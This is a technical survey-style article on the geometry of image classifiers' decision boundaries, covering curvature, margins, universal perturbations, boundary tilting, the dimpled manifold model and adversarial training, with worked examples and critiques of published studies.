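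Positive curvature means the boundary bends around the image, as a sphere bends around its centre. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R in every direction. Negative curvature means the boundary bends away from the image, so the neighbouring class bulges towards it. Doubling every logit doubles both H and the gradient, so the curvature doesn't change.

For an image with d values, the tangent plane has d − 1 dimensions. It contains d − 1 mutually perpendicular principal directions $v_l$, each with its own principal curvature $\kappa_l$, and these determine the curvature in every other tangent direction:

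$$\kappa(v) = \sum_{l=1}^{d-1} \kappa_l \,(v \cdot v_l)^2.$$

The principal directions and principal curvatures are eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the matrix $-PHP/\|\nabla F\|$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$ and $P$ removes the component along the gradient. The average of the principal curvatures is the mean curvature, which is also the expected curvature in a random tangent direction.

These formulas apply only when F is smooth. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and its boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases. Researchers get around this by measuring how the gradient changes over a small finite step, or by replacing ReLU with a smooth activation.

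### A worked example in two dimensions

Place an image at the origin and let the nearest boundary point lie straight ahead at distance 1. Near that point, we can describe the boundary by a parabola. At a sideways distance t, it lies $1 - \kappa t^2/2$ ahead of the image. If we search in a direction at an angle θ to the normal (the straight-ahead direction), after a distance s we are $s\cos\theta$ ahead and $s\sin\theta$ to the side, so we meet the boundary when

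$$s\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{\kappa}{2}\, s^2 \sin^2\theta.$$

For θ = 60° this becomes $\frac{3\kappa}{8}s^2 + \frac{s}{2} - 1 = 0$. The smallest positive solution is the distance to the boundary:

| Curvature | Distance to the nearest boundary point | Distance at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 (flat) | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | never meets it |

The input margin is 1 in all three cases, but a search at 60° gives very different results. At a curvature of −1/6, the search line just touches the boundary at a distance of 4, and with any stronger negative curvature it misses. The distance measured in one direction therefore doesn't determine the distances in other directions. If an attack crosses the boundary at distance 2, the true margin could be 1, much less, or almost 2.

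The curvature at a nearest point at distance ρ cannot exceed 1/ρ, though it can be arbitrarily negative. In this example, if the curvature were above 1, the parabola would come closer to the image on either side than it does straight ahead, and the point straight ahead would no longer be the nearest.

Curvature changes the distance to the boundary far more along a random direction than along one at 60°, because in high dimensions a random direction runs almost parallel to the tangent plane. For a CIFAR-10 image with an input margin of 1, a typical random direction meets a flat boundary at a distance of about 55. In the parabola model, a curvature of +0.01 in that direction reduces the distance to about 12, and with a curvature below about −0.00016 the direction never meets the boundary. These numbers are not predictions, because a parabola fits a real boundary only near the point of contact.

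### Connected regions

A region with a complicated border could be a single piece or many separate pieces, each around a few images. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested which was true for CaffeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. They published a revised version in 2018 as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*.

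Their algorithm takes two points with the same predicted label and tries to join them by a path that never leaves the region. It starts with the straight line. If part of the line lies outside, the algorithm takes the midpoint, moves it into the region by the smallest perturbation it can find (if it isn't there already), and repeats the procedure on the two halves. The researchers tried 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

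- two ordinary images with the same predicted label;
- an ordinary image and an image of something else, perturbed to receive the same label;
- an ordinary image and a random pattern, perturbed in the same way.

The algorithm found a path for every pair. The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were about 0.01% longer than the straight line. A photograph of a puma and a noise pattern that the network labels "puma" therefore seem to lie in the same connected region.

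This is strong evidence but not a proof. The researchers checked each path only at closely spaced points, and a thin sliver of another class could lie between two of them. The 2017 version states that a path always exists, whereas the 2018 version says more cautiously that the evidence hints at one. It is also less surprising than it first appears that the paths are nearly straight. If a small perturbation can move almost any point into a chosen class, the algorithm needs only a small shift to bring back a midpoint that falls outside the class.

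The regions a network assigns to each class are connected but not convex, meaning that some weighted averages of points in a region fall outside it. A random weighted average of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but an average of five or more usually didn't. Other classes' regions can lie between two images with the same label, but a path between the images needs only a tiny detour to avoid them. A large connected region can still have a border very close to every image in it.

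### A few strongly curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues then measured the border's curvature. They took two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and NiN, found an approximate nearest boundary point for each of 1,000 images, and calculated the principal curvatures there. Most were close to zero. The rest included both signs, but negative curvatures outweighed positive ones, so on average the boundary bent away from the image. The researchers saw the same imbalance on ImageNet networks. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign used above, but their algorithm for detecting perturbed images subtracts the logits in the opposite order, which gives "negative" the same meaning.)

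The boundary curved strongly in similar directions near different images. The researchers collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the directions that these had most in common. Near 1,000 images not used in the selection, LeNet's boundary was also much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Shown as images, the shared directions resemble small, localised patches of stripes.

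The first 200 shared directions span a subspace that also contains much of the networks' weakness. Noise inside it changed LeNet's labels far more often than noise of equal length outside it. The researchers also measured what fraction of each perturbation's length lay in the subspace:

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
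| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Image gradient (roughly, a shift of the picture) | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Random noise scores about 0.255, which is the value expected by chance, √(200/3,072). Squared length adds up over perpendicular directions, and about 41% of the squared length of LeNet's adversarial perturbations lies in a subspace with 6.5% of the dimensions. Only 1% of the squared length of the difference between two images lies there, which fits the finding that lines between images mostly stay inside the region.

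This overlap does not follow from the definitions, because the principal directions at any boundary point are perpendicular to the normal, and the shortest perturbation runs along the normal. An image's own curved directions therefore have no component along its own adversarial perturbation, so the overlap must come from directions that are curved near other images. However, the overlap is a correlation, and both the curvature and the vulnerability could result from the patterns to which a network's filters respond most strongly. More than half of the squared length of the adversarial perturbations also lies outside the subspace.

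### One perturbation for many images

Shared directions help to explain universal perturbations, in which adding a single pattern to every image changes the labels of most of them. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) define such a perturbation by a maximum length and a maximum share δ of images whose labels it leaves unchanged, then examine what shape of boundary would allow a short one. Their theorems set every image's input margin to 1, so the lengths below are multiples of the margin.

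They start with flat boundaries. If the shortest perturbations of all images lie in a subspace of dimension m, there is a single direction that fools at least a share 1 − δ of them within a distance of

$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta},$$

where e is about 2.718. The theorem lets us add the pattern to some images and subtract it from others. Without this freedom, one pattern could fool only half of the images under a two-class linear classifier with balanced classes, because it pushes every image the same way.

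For a linear classifier with L classes, the shortest perturbations lie in a subspace whose dimension m is at most L − 1. With ten classes and δ = 0.2, the formula gives a length of about 25 margins, compared with about 55 for random noise on a CIFAR-10 image. In deep networks, the shortest perturbations also lie roughly in a subspace, but its dimension is typically larger than the number of classes. The guaranteed length is then too large to explain the very short universal perturbations researchers have found.

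The explanation for curved boundaries uses a subspace in which the boundary bends around nearly every image, with curvature of at least κ along most directions. This has to hold throughout a neighbourhood and not only at the nearest point. A random vector from an m-dimensional subspace of this kind is then likely to be universal at a length of about

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

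The parabola explains the second term. If we move exactly sideways from the image, we reach the boundary when $\kappa t^2/2 = 1$, at a distance of $\sqrt{2/\kappa}$, which agrees with the theorem up to a constant factor. We would never reach a flat boundary this way. The first term covers random vectors that point slightly backwards, away from the boundary. With κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5.6 margins, and we no longer have to subtract the pattern from some of the images.

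Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks have shared directions of positive curvature, and that random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions work very well as universal perturbations. The average curvature can still be negative, because it is taken over thousands of directions and the theorem requires only a small set of positive ones.

They present their result as the opposite of explanations that blame flat or nearly linear boundaries. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because they concern different perturbations. A perturbation made for one image can follow the normal to the boundary, where a flat approximation works well. For most images, a universal perturbation points well away from the normal, so the boundary's curvature determines whether the perturbation reaches it.

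### Detecting a perturbed image from the curvature

The sign of the curvature depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. If the boundary bends away from a clean image, it bends around a perturbed copy that has just crossed it. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that estimates the mean curvature and flags an image as perturbed if the estimate is above a threshold.

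The detector averages the curvature over random directions, because calculating thousands of principal curvatures for every image would take too long. It uses derivatives at the image itself to avoid searching for the nearest boundary point. It repeats this estimate for the boundary with every other class and averages the results. When it flags an image, it returns the class with the highest positive curvature as a guess at the original label.

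On LeNet, the sign of the mean curvature alone identified 97% of clean and 96% of perturbed images, and on NiN it identified 94% and 93%. On ImageNet, the detector with the best threshold was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet. It recovered the original labels of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19.

The perturbations in these tests came from DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack that stops just across the boundary. When the researchers multiplied the perturbations by 2 and by 5, the detector's accuracy fell, because the image had moved away from the part of the boundary whose shape the detector uses to identify it. They therefore suggest combining the detector with others that work better on large perturbations. They did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it and chooses perturbations to evade it, so the results don't establish that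 it would work as a defence.

### Fifty directions around each image

The nearest boundary point lies in one direction from the input, and the curvature there describes the boundary only close to that point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for many boundary points close to the same image.

Paiton and colleagues first search for a short perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on. Each step minimises a combination of the perturbation's ℓ2 length and the inverse of the classifier's loss, while requiring that the label changes, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, and the new perturbation is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Some earlier studies clipped pixel values to the permitted range only after choosing perpendicular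 directions, which Paiton and colleagues show tilts the directions towards each other. When they checked two such methods on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained perpendicular.

They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all correctly classified by the networks under study. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, and compared an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each. The search found 50 perpendicular directions for every image. The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks when the perturbation follows only the first or only the tenth of these directions:

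| ℓ2 length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 along the first direction was enough to fool the ordinary network on nearly half of the images, and one of length 0.25 along the tenth direction fooled it on almost 90%. These perturbations are tiny compared with the images, whose ℓ2 lengths are usually in the tens.

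With a linear classifier and ten classes, an image has at most nine borders with other classes, each with one normal. Apart from the effect of the pixel limits, an exact search would use up these normals within nine steps, and every remaining direction would run parallel to all the borders. Finding fifty directions in which the boundary is close therefore suggests that it bends or folds near the image. However, some of the later directions may result from an imprecise search, because if the first perturbation is slightly off the normal, part of the normal is left for the next one.

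The researchers also searched for the boundary between these directions, along 100 random mixtures of them in subspaces of up to 50 dimensions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more and more slowly as they added dimensions. For some images, though, the boundary was much further between two of the directions than along either one.

These distances exclude every boundary point that fell outside the permitted pixel range. In some subspaces, the researchers could use only about 40% of the random mixtures for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded points are probably further away, so the true average distance in these subspaces is likely larger than reported.

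### Corrected curvature measurements

Paiton and colleagues also derived a formula for the boundary's curvature from first principles, because they suspected errors in earlier formulas. They tested each formula on spheres of known radius, where every principal curvature should be one over the radius. Theirs was correct to within rounding error. The version in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by several orders of magnitude in many cases. As printed, it removes the gradient component without first scaling the gradient to length 1, and the same expression appears in the 2017 study of LeNet and NiN. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier calculations may still have been right for the networks studied.

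They also list a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues as inaccurate, but this criticism seems too harsh. In n dimensions with radius r, the formula's average error is exactly 1/(nr) in every test. We would expect this error if the formula gave n − 1 correct curvatures and one extra zero for the normal direction, which is not a curvature of the boundary.

They used the new formula to measure boundary curvature in ResNet-50 networks with a smooth activation, on 50 images and in ten directions per image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the ordinarily trained network, the mean curvature tended to be negative near images, as in the 2017 study. The curvature was more extreme within the subspaces found by the search than within random subspaces. The earlier description of the boundary therefore still holds, despite the doubts about the formula behind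 it.

The boundary could have negative curvature and still be close to the image in 50 perpendicular directions if neighbouring classes bulged gently towards the image from many sides. The boundary would bend away from the image at the tip of each bulge, and a short step from the image in another direction would reach the next bulge. This would also explain why the boundary recedes between the directions for some images, although the study did not test this explanation directly.

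Adversarial training changed this geometry far more than the choice of architecture did. It moved the boundary away from the images, as the table shows (the paper's abstract uses the word "reduce" for these distances, but its measurements show an increase). It also flattened the boundary, more so near images than far from them. Other researchers have tried to make networks robust by penalising curvature directly during training.

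After adversarial training of ResNet-50, the wrong labels reached along the 50 directions were also more evenly spread for eight of the ten classes. For the WideResNet, this was true of only six.

Paiton and colleagues use these results to reject two earlier explanations of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples are isolated points, and Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. Paiton and colleagues think the measurements support the rival account, in which adversarial examples fill large continuous regions. They also confirm earlier reports that adversarial training flattens the boundary.

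The case against isolated points is strong for these networks, because random mixtures of the directions kept meeting a nearby boundary. Several broader conclusions would go beyond what such a search can support:

- Each distance is only an upper limit on the true one.
- The search is greedy. It fixes each direction before it looks for the next, so another set of 50 directions might lie closer overall.
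- The search stopped at 50 directions for every image. This is 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions, so the total number of close directions remains unknown.
- A hundred images cannot reveal rare cases, and the selection excluded every image that a network misclassified. For CIFAR-10, the researchers also used only one training run per network.

On MNIST, the same search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. The researchers think this is because most pixels in a digit are already close to black or white, which leaves the perturbation little room. Results may differ for other kinds of image.

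### Estimating how much boundary there is

The boundary of a d-dimensional region has a size, which is the high-dimensional counterpart of surface area. In a given space, a smooth boundary is smaller than a crumpled one. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, call this size volume and estimate it without tracing the boundary.

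They surround the boundary with a thin tube that contains every point within a distance ε of it. A formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 relates the volume of such a tube to the surface inside it:

$$V(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon A + \text{terms in } \varepsilon^3, \varepsilon^5, \ldots$$

Here A is the size of the surface, and the later terms depend on its curvature. For a very thin tube these terms are negligible, so doubling the size of the boundary doubles the volume of the tube.

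The volume of the tube is easy to estimate by sampling because the sampling error depends on the number of points, not on the dimension. The researchers draw 100,000 random points from a chosen part of the input space and count how many have an adversarial example within ε. They test each point with the fast gradient sign method, which measures distance in ℓ∞, whereas Weyl's formula requires ℓ2. They argue that the ratio between the two distances is almost the same for nearly all flat boundaries in high dimensions, so the change of norm only rescales the result.

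The measurements cover three parts of the input space: the whole cube of possible images, small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around points where a line between two training images of different classes crosses the boundary. Measurements over the whole cube were noisy and had little bearing on the task, since most images in it look like static.

The experiments varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. Ten networks were trained at each setting on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). For convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the amount of boundary between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. The abstract describes boundary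 volume as inversely proportional to accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these results justify.

The estimate is a lower bound, because the attack can miss a boundary within reach. The researchers warn that it becomes unreliable far from the training data, where the gradient can shrink to zero. Their networks were small, and because they used ReLU, their boundaries have creases, so Weyl's formula for smooth surfaces applies only approximately. On MNIST, the tube near the training images grew faster than linearly with ε, which the researchers attribute to curvature. They suggest that measurements at several values of ε could eventually be used to estimate curvature.

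Boundary volume near the training images depends on how often a random point close to an image falls next to the boundary, whereas the input margin depends only on the closest boundary point, which random sampling will almost never find. Two networks could therefore have the same amount of boundary around an image but different margins. If the boundary is spread evenly at a moderate distance in one network but reaches almost to the image at one point in the other, the second would be much easier to fool.

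## How training sets the distance to the boundary

A network with random weights has small input margins by default. Training could enlarge them, but ordinary training does not ask for this. It adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the training images. With two classes, the loss at an image x is

$$\ell(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{-F(x)}\right),$$

where F(x) is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. This loss depends only on the value of F at the image, whereas the input margin depends on where F reaches zero. Doubling F everywhere, which doesn't move the boundary, cuts the loss at an image with F(x) = 2 from 0.127 to 0.018.

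Suppose z is the nearest boundary point and a training step changes F(z) by a small amount ΔF. To first order, the boundary near z then moves by

$$\frac{\Delta F}{\|\nabla F(z)\|},$$

away from the image if ΔF is positive and towards it if ΔF is negative. The margin therefore grows when F rises at the boundary point. Ordinary training has no image there, so what happens at z is a side effect of changes that the network makes for the sake of the training images.

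### Distances during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) measured this side effect. They trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and a fully connected network on MNIST. After every epoch they ran the DeepFool attack on 1,000 randomly chosen images and averaged the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths of the perturbations.

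On Fashion-MNIST, the average margin was very small before training and jumped after the first epoch. It then declined and never returned to that peak. The decline was steepest in the early epochs but continued late in training, when accuracy was hardly changing. Training and test images had nearly the same margins throughout. On MNIST, the decline after the first epoch was small but visible. The abstract includes the same claim for CIFAR-10, but the paper defers those results to a future version, so the published evidence comes from two datasets of small greyscale images.

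Mickisch and colleagues point out that the margins shrank even while the test error was still falling. This is hard to reconcile with overfitting, where a network memorises its training images and may bend its boundary unnecessarily close to them. They also reject the idea that the networks were too small to combine accuracy with large margins, because the same architectures kept larger margins under adversarial training. The MNIST results support this second argument well, since adversarial training nearly doubled the average ℓ2 margin there and the error still fell to a near-optimal level.

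Part of the decline comes from misclassified images, which lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Cross-entropy penalises mistakes most heavily, so training pushes the boundary towards these images. When the boundary passes one of them, the image becomes correctly classified with a tiny margin, which lowers the average for correctly classified images. According to Mickisch and colleagues, this effect cannot account for the whole decline among correctly classified images.

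The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes another hypothesis, that images stop influencing the boundary once the network classifies them correctly, so the boundary stays close to them. This would explain why margins stay small, but not why they keep shrinking.

All these distances are upper limits on the true margins, so a falling curve could in principle mean that DeepFool gets closer to the true margin on a trained network than on a half-trained one. Mickisch and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements with other attacks and with methods that give lower limits.

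### Margins in different directions

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the margin separately in many subspaces, because an average margin does not show which properties of the images determine where the boundary lies. For each subspace, they used a version of DeepFool that could only perturb the image within it.

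They first tried this on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 contained only random noise. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers learned the task perfectly. The median distances to its boundary were:

| Permitted perturbations | Median ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| Along the informative direction | 2.5 |
| Anywhere in the 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
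| In a random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102.0 |
| In a random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole space | 27.9 |

The boundary was close in the direction that separated the classes and far away in the others. The choice of subspace matters because even a random subspace overlaps slightly with the informative direction, which is enough to bring the boundary much closer (last row).

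For real images, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins along the frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were much more even. For each dataset, the pattern was similar across architectures.

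This pattern could still come from the networks themselves, if they are insensitive to fine detail. To test this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. People can't recognize the swapped images, but LeNet scored 99.34% on the swapped MNIST digits, against 99.35% on the originals. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones. The position of the boundary therefore depends heavily on the data.

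In a second experiment, the researchers blurred the CIFAR-10 training images by keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 block of frequencies out of 32 × 32. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images had very large margins at high frequencies. It still classified 89.67% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.03% for a network trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals classified only 27.45% of the blurred images correctly, so it relied on fine detail that it largely did not need.

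A network can have a large margin along a direction that contains useful information if it does not use that information. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits without their low frequencies reached 98.71% accuracy, so the high frequencies are informative. Networks trained on the normal digits make little use of them and so have large margins in those directions.

### Small changes in the data, large changes in the boundary

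Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with two features, either of which separates the classes. Along the first, the classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a small distance ε, so a single flat boundary can separate them, but it can be at most ε from the data. Along the second, the classes alternate at positions 10 units apart, so separating them takes many parallel boundaries, but these can be as far as 5 units from the data.

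When ε was below 0.2, the networks used the second feature and almost ignored the first. Above 0.5 they switched abruptly to the first. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, but after the switch the margin was only about a tenth of what was available, because training had produced a simple boundary instead of a more distant one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training tends to put all images of a class into one connected region, joined by straight paths where possible, but they do not claim that this is the only cause of the switch.

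Altering 100 CIFAR-10 training images was enough to move the decision boundary of a trained ResNet-18 near those images. The researchers shifted each image just across the boundary, kept its correct label, and trained the network further. The boundary then retreated a long way in the direction of the shift. It changed much less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

Training also removes boundaries that the data no longer support, even when those boundaries do no harm. A DenseNet-121 trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 classified 57.29% of the high-frequency test images correctly. The boundaries behind this accuracy had not harmed performance on the low-frequency images. But after 30 more epochs on the low-frequency images alone, high-frequency accuracy fell to 10.01%, the level of guessing, and the margins at high frequencies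 became very large. Another 30 epochs on the mixture restored the accuracy to 59.11%, along with most of the lost boundary.

These experiments establish that the boundary follows the data, but not why it ends up so close to them. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. Scheidegger, Fernandez and Moore (2024) still mention several hypotheses, including the high dimension of the data and a tendency of the models to put boundaries near data points.

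### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, observe that images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt in a direction of low variation while changing the labels of few real images, and the tilt brings it closer to all of them.

For a linear classifier this is easy to calculate. Take the average image of each class and let D be the distance between the two averages. The boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them, is D/2 from each. If we tilt it by an angle δ about the midpoint, the distance becomes

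$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\delta.$$

A tilt of 60° halves the distance, and a tilt of 84° reduces it to about a tenth. If the images do not vary in the direction of the tilt, every image keeps its label at any angle below 90°. In an example from Tanay and Griffin, the variance in the tilt direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° then changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, while cos δ falls by a factor of 6.3.

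Tanay and Griffin argue that training tilts the boundary through overfitting. In one artificial task, half of each image was random noise and the other half was entirely black or entirely white. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could get below an error rate of 2.5%. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep the data points away from its boundary. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, the boundary tilted by only 3°. Without it, the boundary tilted by 87°, which let the classifier fit even the pure-noise images perfectly. The perturbations that fooled this classifier were faint and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

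They found the same relationship when classifying handwritten 3s and 7s. As they weakened the regularisation in seven steps, the tilt grew from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at intermediate tilts, and the strongest tilts came with overfitting. Whitening, a common preparation step that rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, produced an extreme case. It magnified numerical residue in directions with practically no variation, and the classifier relied on this residue. The classifier's test error was just 1.5%, but perturbations with a length of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could change its labels.

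If deep networks behave the same way, their small margins come from directions in which the data vary little, and suitable regularisation should enlarge the margins with little loss of accuracy. Tanay and Griffin offer this only as a hypothesis, and admit that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively for this purpose. The results of Mickisch and colleagues count against the claim that overfitting causes the tilt, because the boundary moved closer to the images while the test error was still improving. The boundary could also tilt without overfitting, since tilting reduces accuracy so little, but then something else would have to explain the tilt. In the MNIST experiments, the boundary never tilted in directions where the training images did not vary at all.

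### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the boundary is close because a network trained only for accuracy uses faint patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Images contain many such patterns. People do not notice them, but they help to predict the label, including on new images.

Faint patterns can produce both high accuracy and small margins. Suppose an image consists of 900 independent values, each with noise of standard deviation 1. In one class every value has an average of +0.1, and in the other −0.1. The sign of a single value matches the class only 54% of the time. The sum of all 900 averages +90 or −90, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 30, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. But shifting every value by 0.2 toward the other class, a fifth of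 the noise's standard deviation, reverses the sign of the sum's average and reduces the accuracy to 0.13%.

The best-known evidence is an experiment with mislabelled images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole. The experimenters train a network, then perturb every training image until the network assigns it to the other class. They then train a new network only on the perturbed images, using the newly assigned classes as labels. To a person, every cat in this training set is labelled "guacamole" and vice versa. The new network nevertheless labels a large share of normal test images correctly, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to real cats and guacamole.

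The frequency experiments fit this account, since networks trained on CIFAR-10 depended on fine detail that people barely use. They also help with the account's main weakness, which is that it lacks an independent description of the fragile features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues object that it does not specify what these features are or how a network builds a boundary from them, and Shamir and colleagues find it unclear what makes one feature more robust than another. Without such a description, almost any adversarial perturbation could count as evidence for fragile features.

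The account implies that, to change the predicted class, a perturbation has to be about as large as the difference between the classes in the features the network uses. To enlarge the margin, the network has to stop using features that differ only slightly between classes. Its ordinary accuracy will fall if those features were useful for classification.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain the same facts by the shape of the boundary. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional example. If the paper has red and blue dots on it, then in their account the boundary between the colors lies almost flat against the paper, passing just below the red dots and just above the blue ones, rather than cutting through it like a wall.

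In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the randomly placed boundary moves towards the image manifold and clings to it. In the second, slower phase, the boundary forms shallow dimples around the training images so that each ends up on the correct side. Shallow dimples are easier to make than deep ones, and they are sufficient if the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold. This steep slope puts the boundary very close to every image. The shortest perturbation then leaves the manifold almost at right angles, which would explain why it looks like noise and does not resemble the target class.

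In two and three dimensions, where Shamir and colleagues could plot the boundary, small networks behaved this way. For real images, they approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it. The codes had 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The researchers then ran an attack three times, once without restrictions, once only along the manifold and once only perpendicular to it. The table gives the average length of the perturbations relative to the unrestricted attack, and adds the value $\sqrt{d/m}$ that we would expect for a random subspace with as many dimensions as the manifold:

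| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the manifold | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Along the manifold | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected for a random subspace | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Perturbations along the manifold had to be several times longer, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they looked more meaningful. One made a plane resemble a bird. But the bottom row shows that any small subspace would have required longer perturbations. The manifold directions worked less well than random ones only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet they worked better, although they should work worse if the boundary stays close to the manifold. The angles of the unrestricted perturbations follow the same pattern. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be an exception because a linear classifier can solve it.

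The autoencoders are another reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while the unrestricted perturbations were about 0.3 long. The researchers therefore measured the manifold's direction at a point some 25 times further from the image than the boundary.

Measurements during training give mixed support for the two phases. Shamir and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and saw the average distance to the boundary drop in the first few epochs, then fluctuate without falling further. Mickisch and colleagues, who used smaller networks on simpler images, saw a rise after the first epoch and then a decline that continued for the rest of training. Both groups found small distances at the start, as the theory of random networks predicts, so the boundary does not have to move far to reach the images.

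Shamir and colleagues also use their model to explain the experiment with wrong labels. In the model, the perturbed images lie on a slightly displaced manifold, on the other side of the first network's boundary. A second network that separates them by their new labels learns nearly the same boundary. Shamir and colleagues therefore regard the two accounts as compatible, with fragile features corresponding to directions that leave the manifold. The main open problem they list is why perturbations often transfer between networks.

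Ilyas and colleagues expect adversarial training to make the network use different features, while Shamir and colleagues expect it to leave the boundary much the same but with deeper dimples. In the dimpled model, adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary perpendicular to the manifold but hardly changes the distance along the manifold. If this were exactly right, the distance along the manifold would cap the margin, and adversarial training could raise the average margin on CIFAR-10 to at most about 1.9.

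### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the loss at each image. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within a distance ε of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell_\theta(x_n + r, \, y_n),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and $y_n$ for the correct label of image $x_n$. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so a fixed-budget attack approximates it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and returns to the permitted set whenever it leaves it. If the perturbed image has crossed the boundary, the training step raises the logit of the correct class there, on the far side, and this tends to push the boundary outwards.

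The networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained in 2020 show the gain and the cost. They used seven PGD steps for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took a ready-made network for ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
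| ResNet-18, MNIST | 2 | 99.53% | 98.89% | 80.26% |
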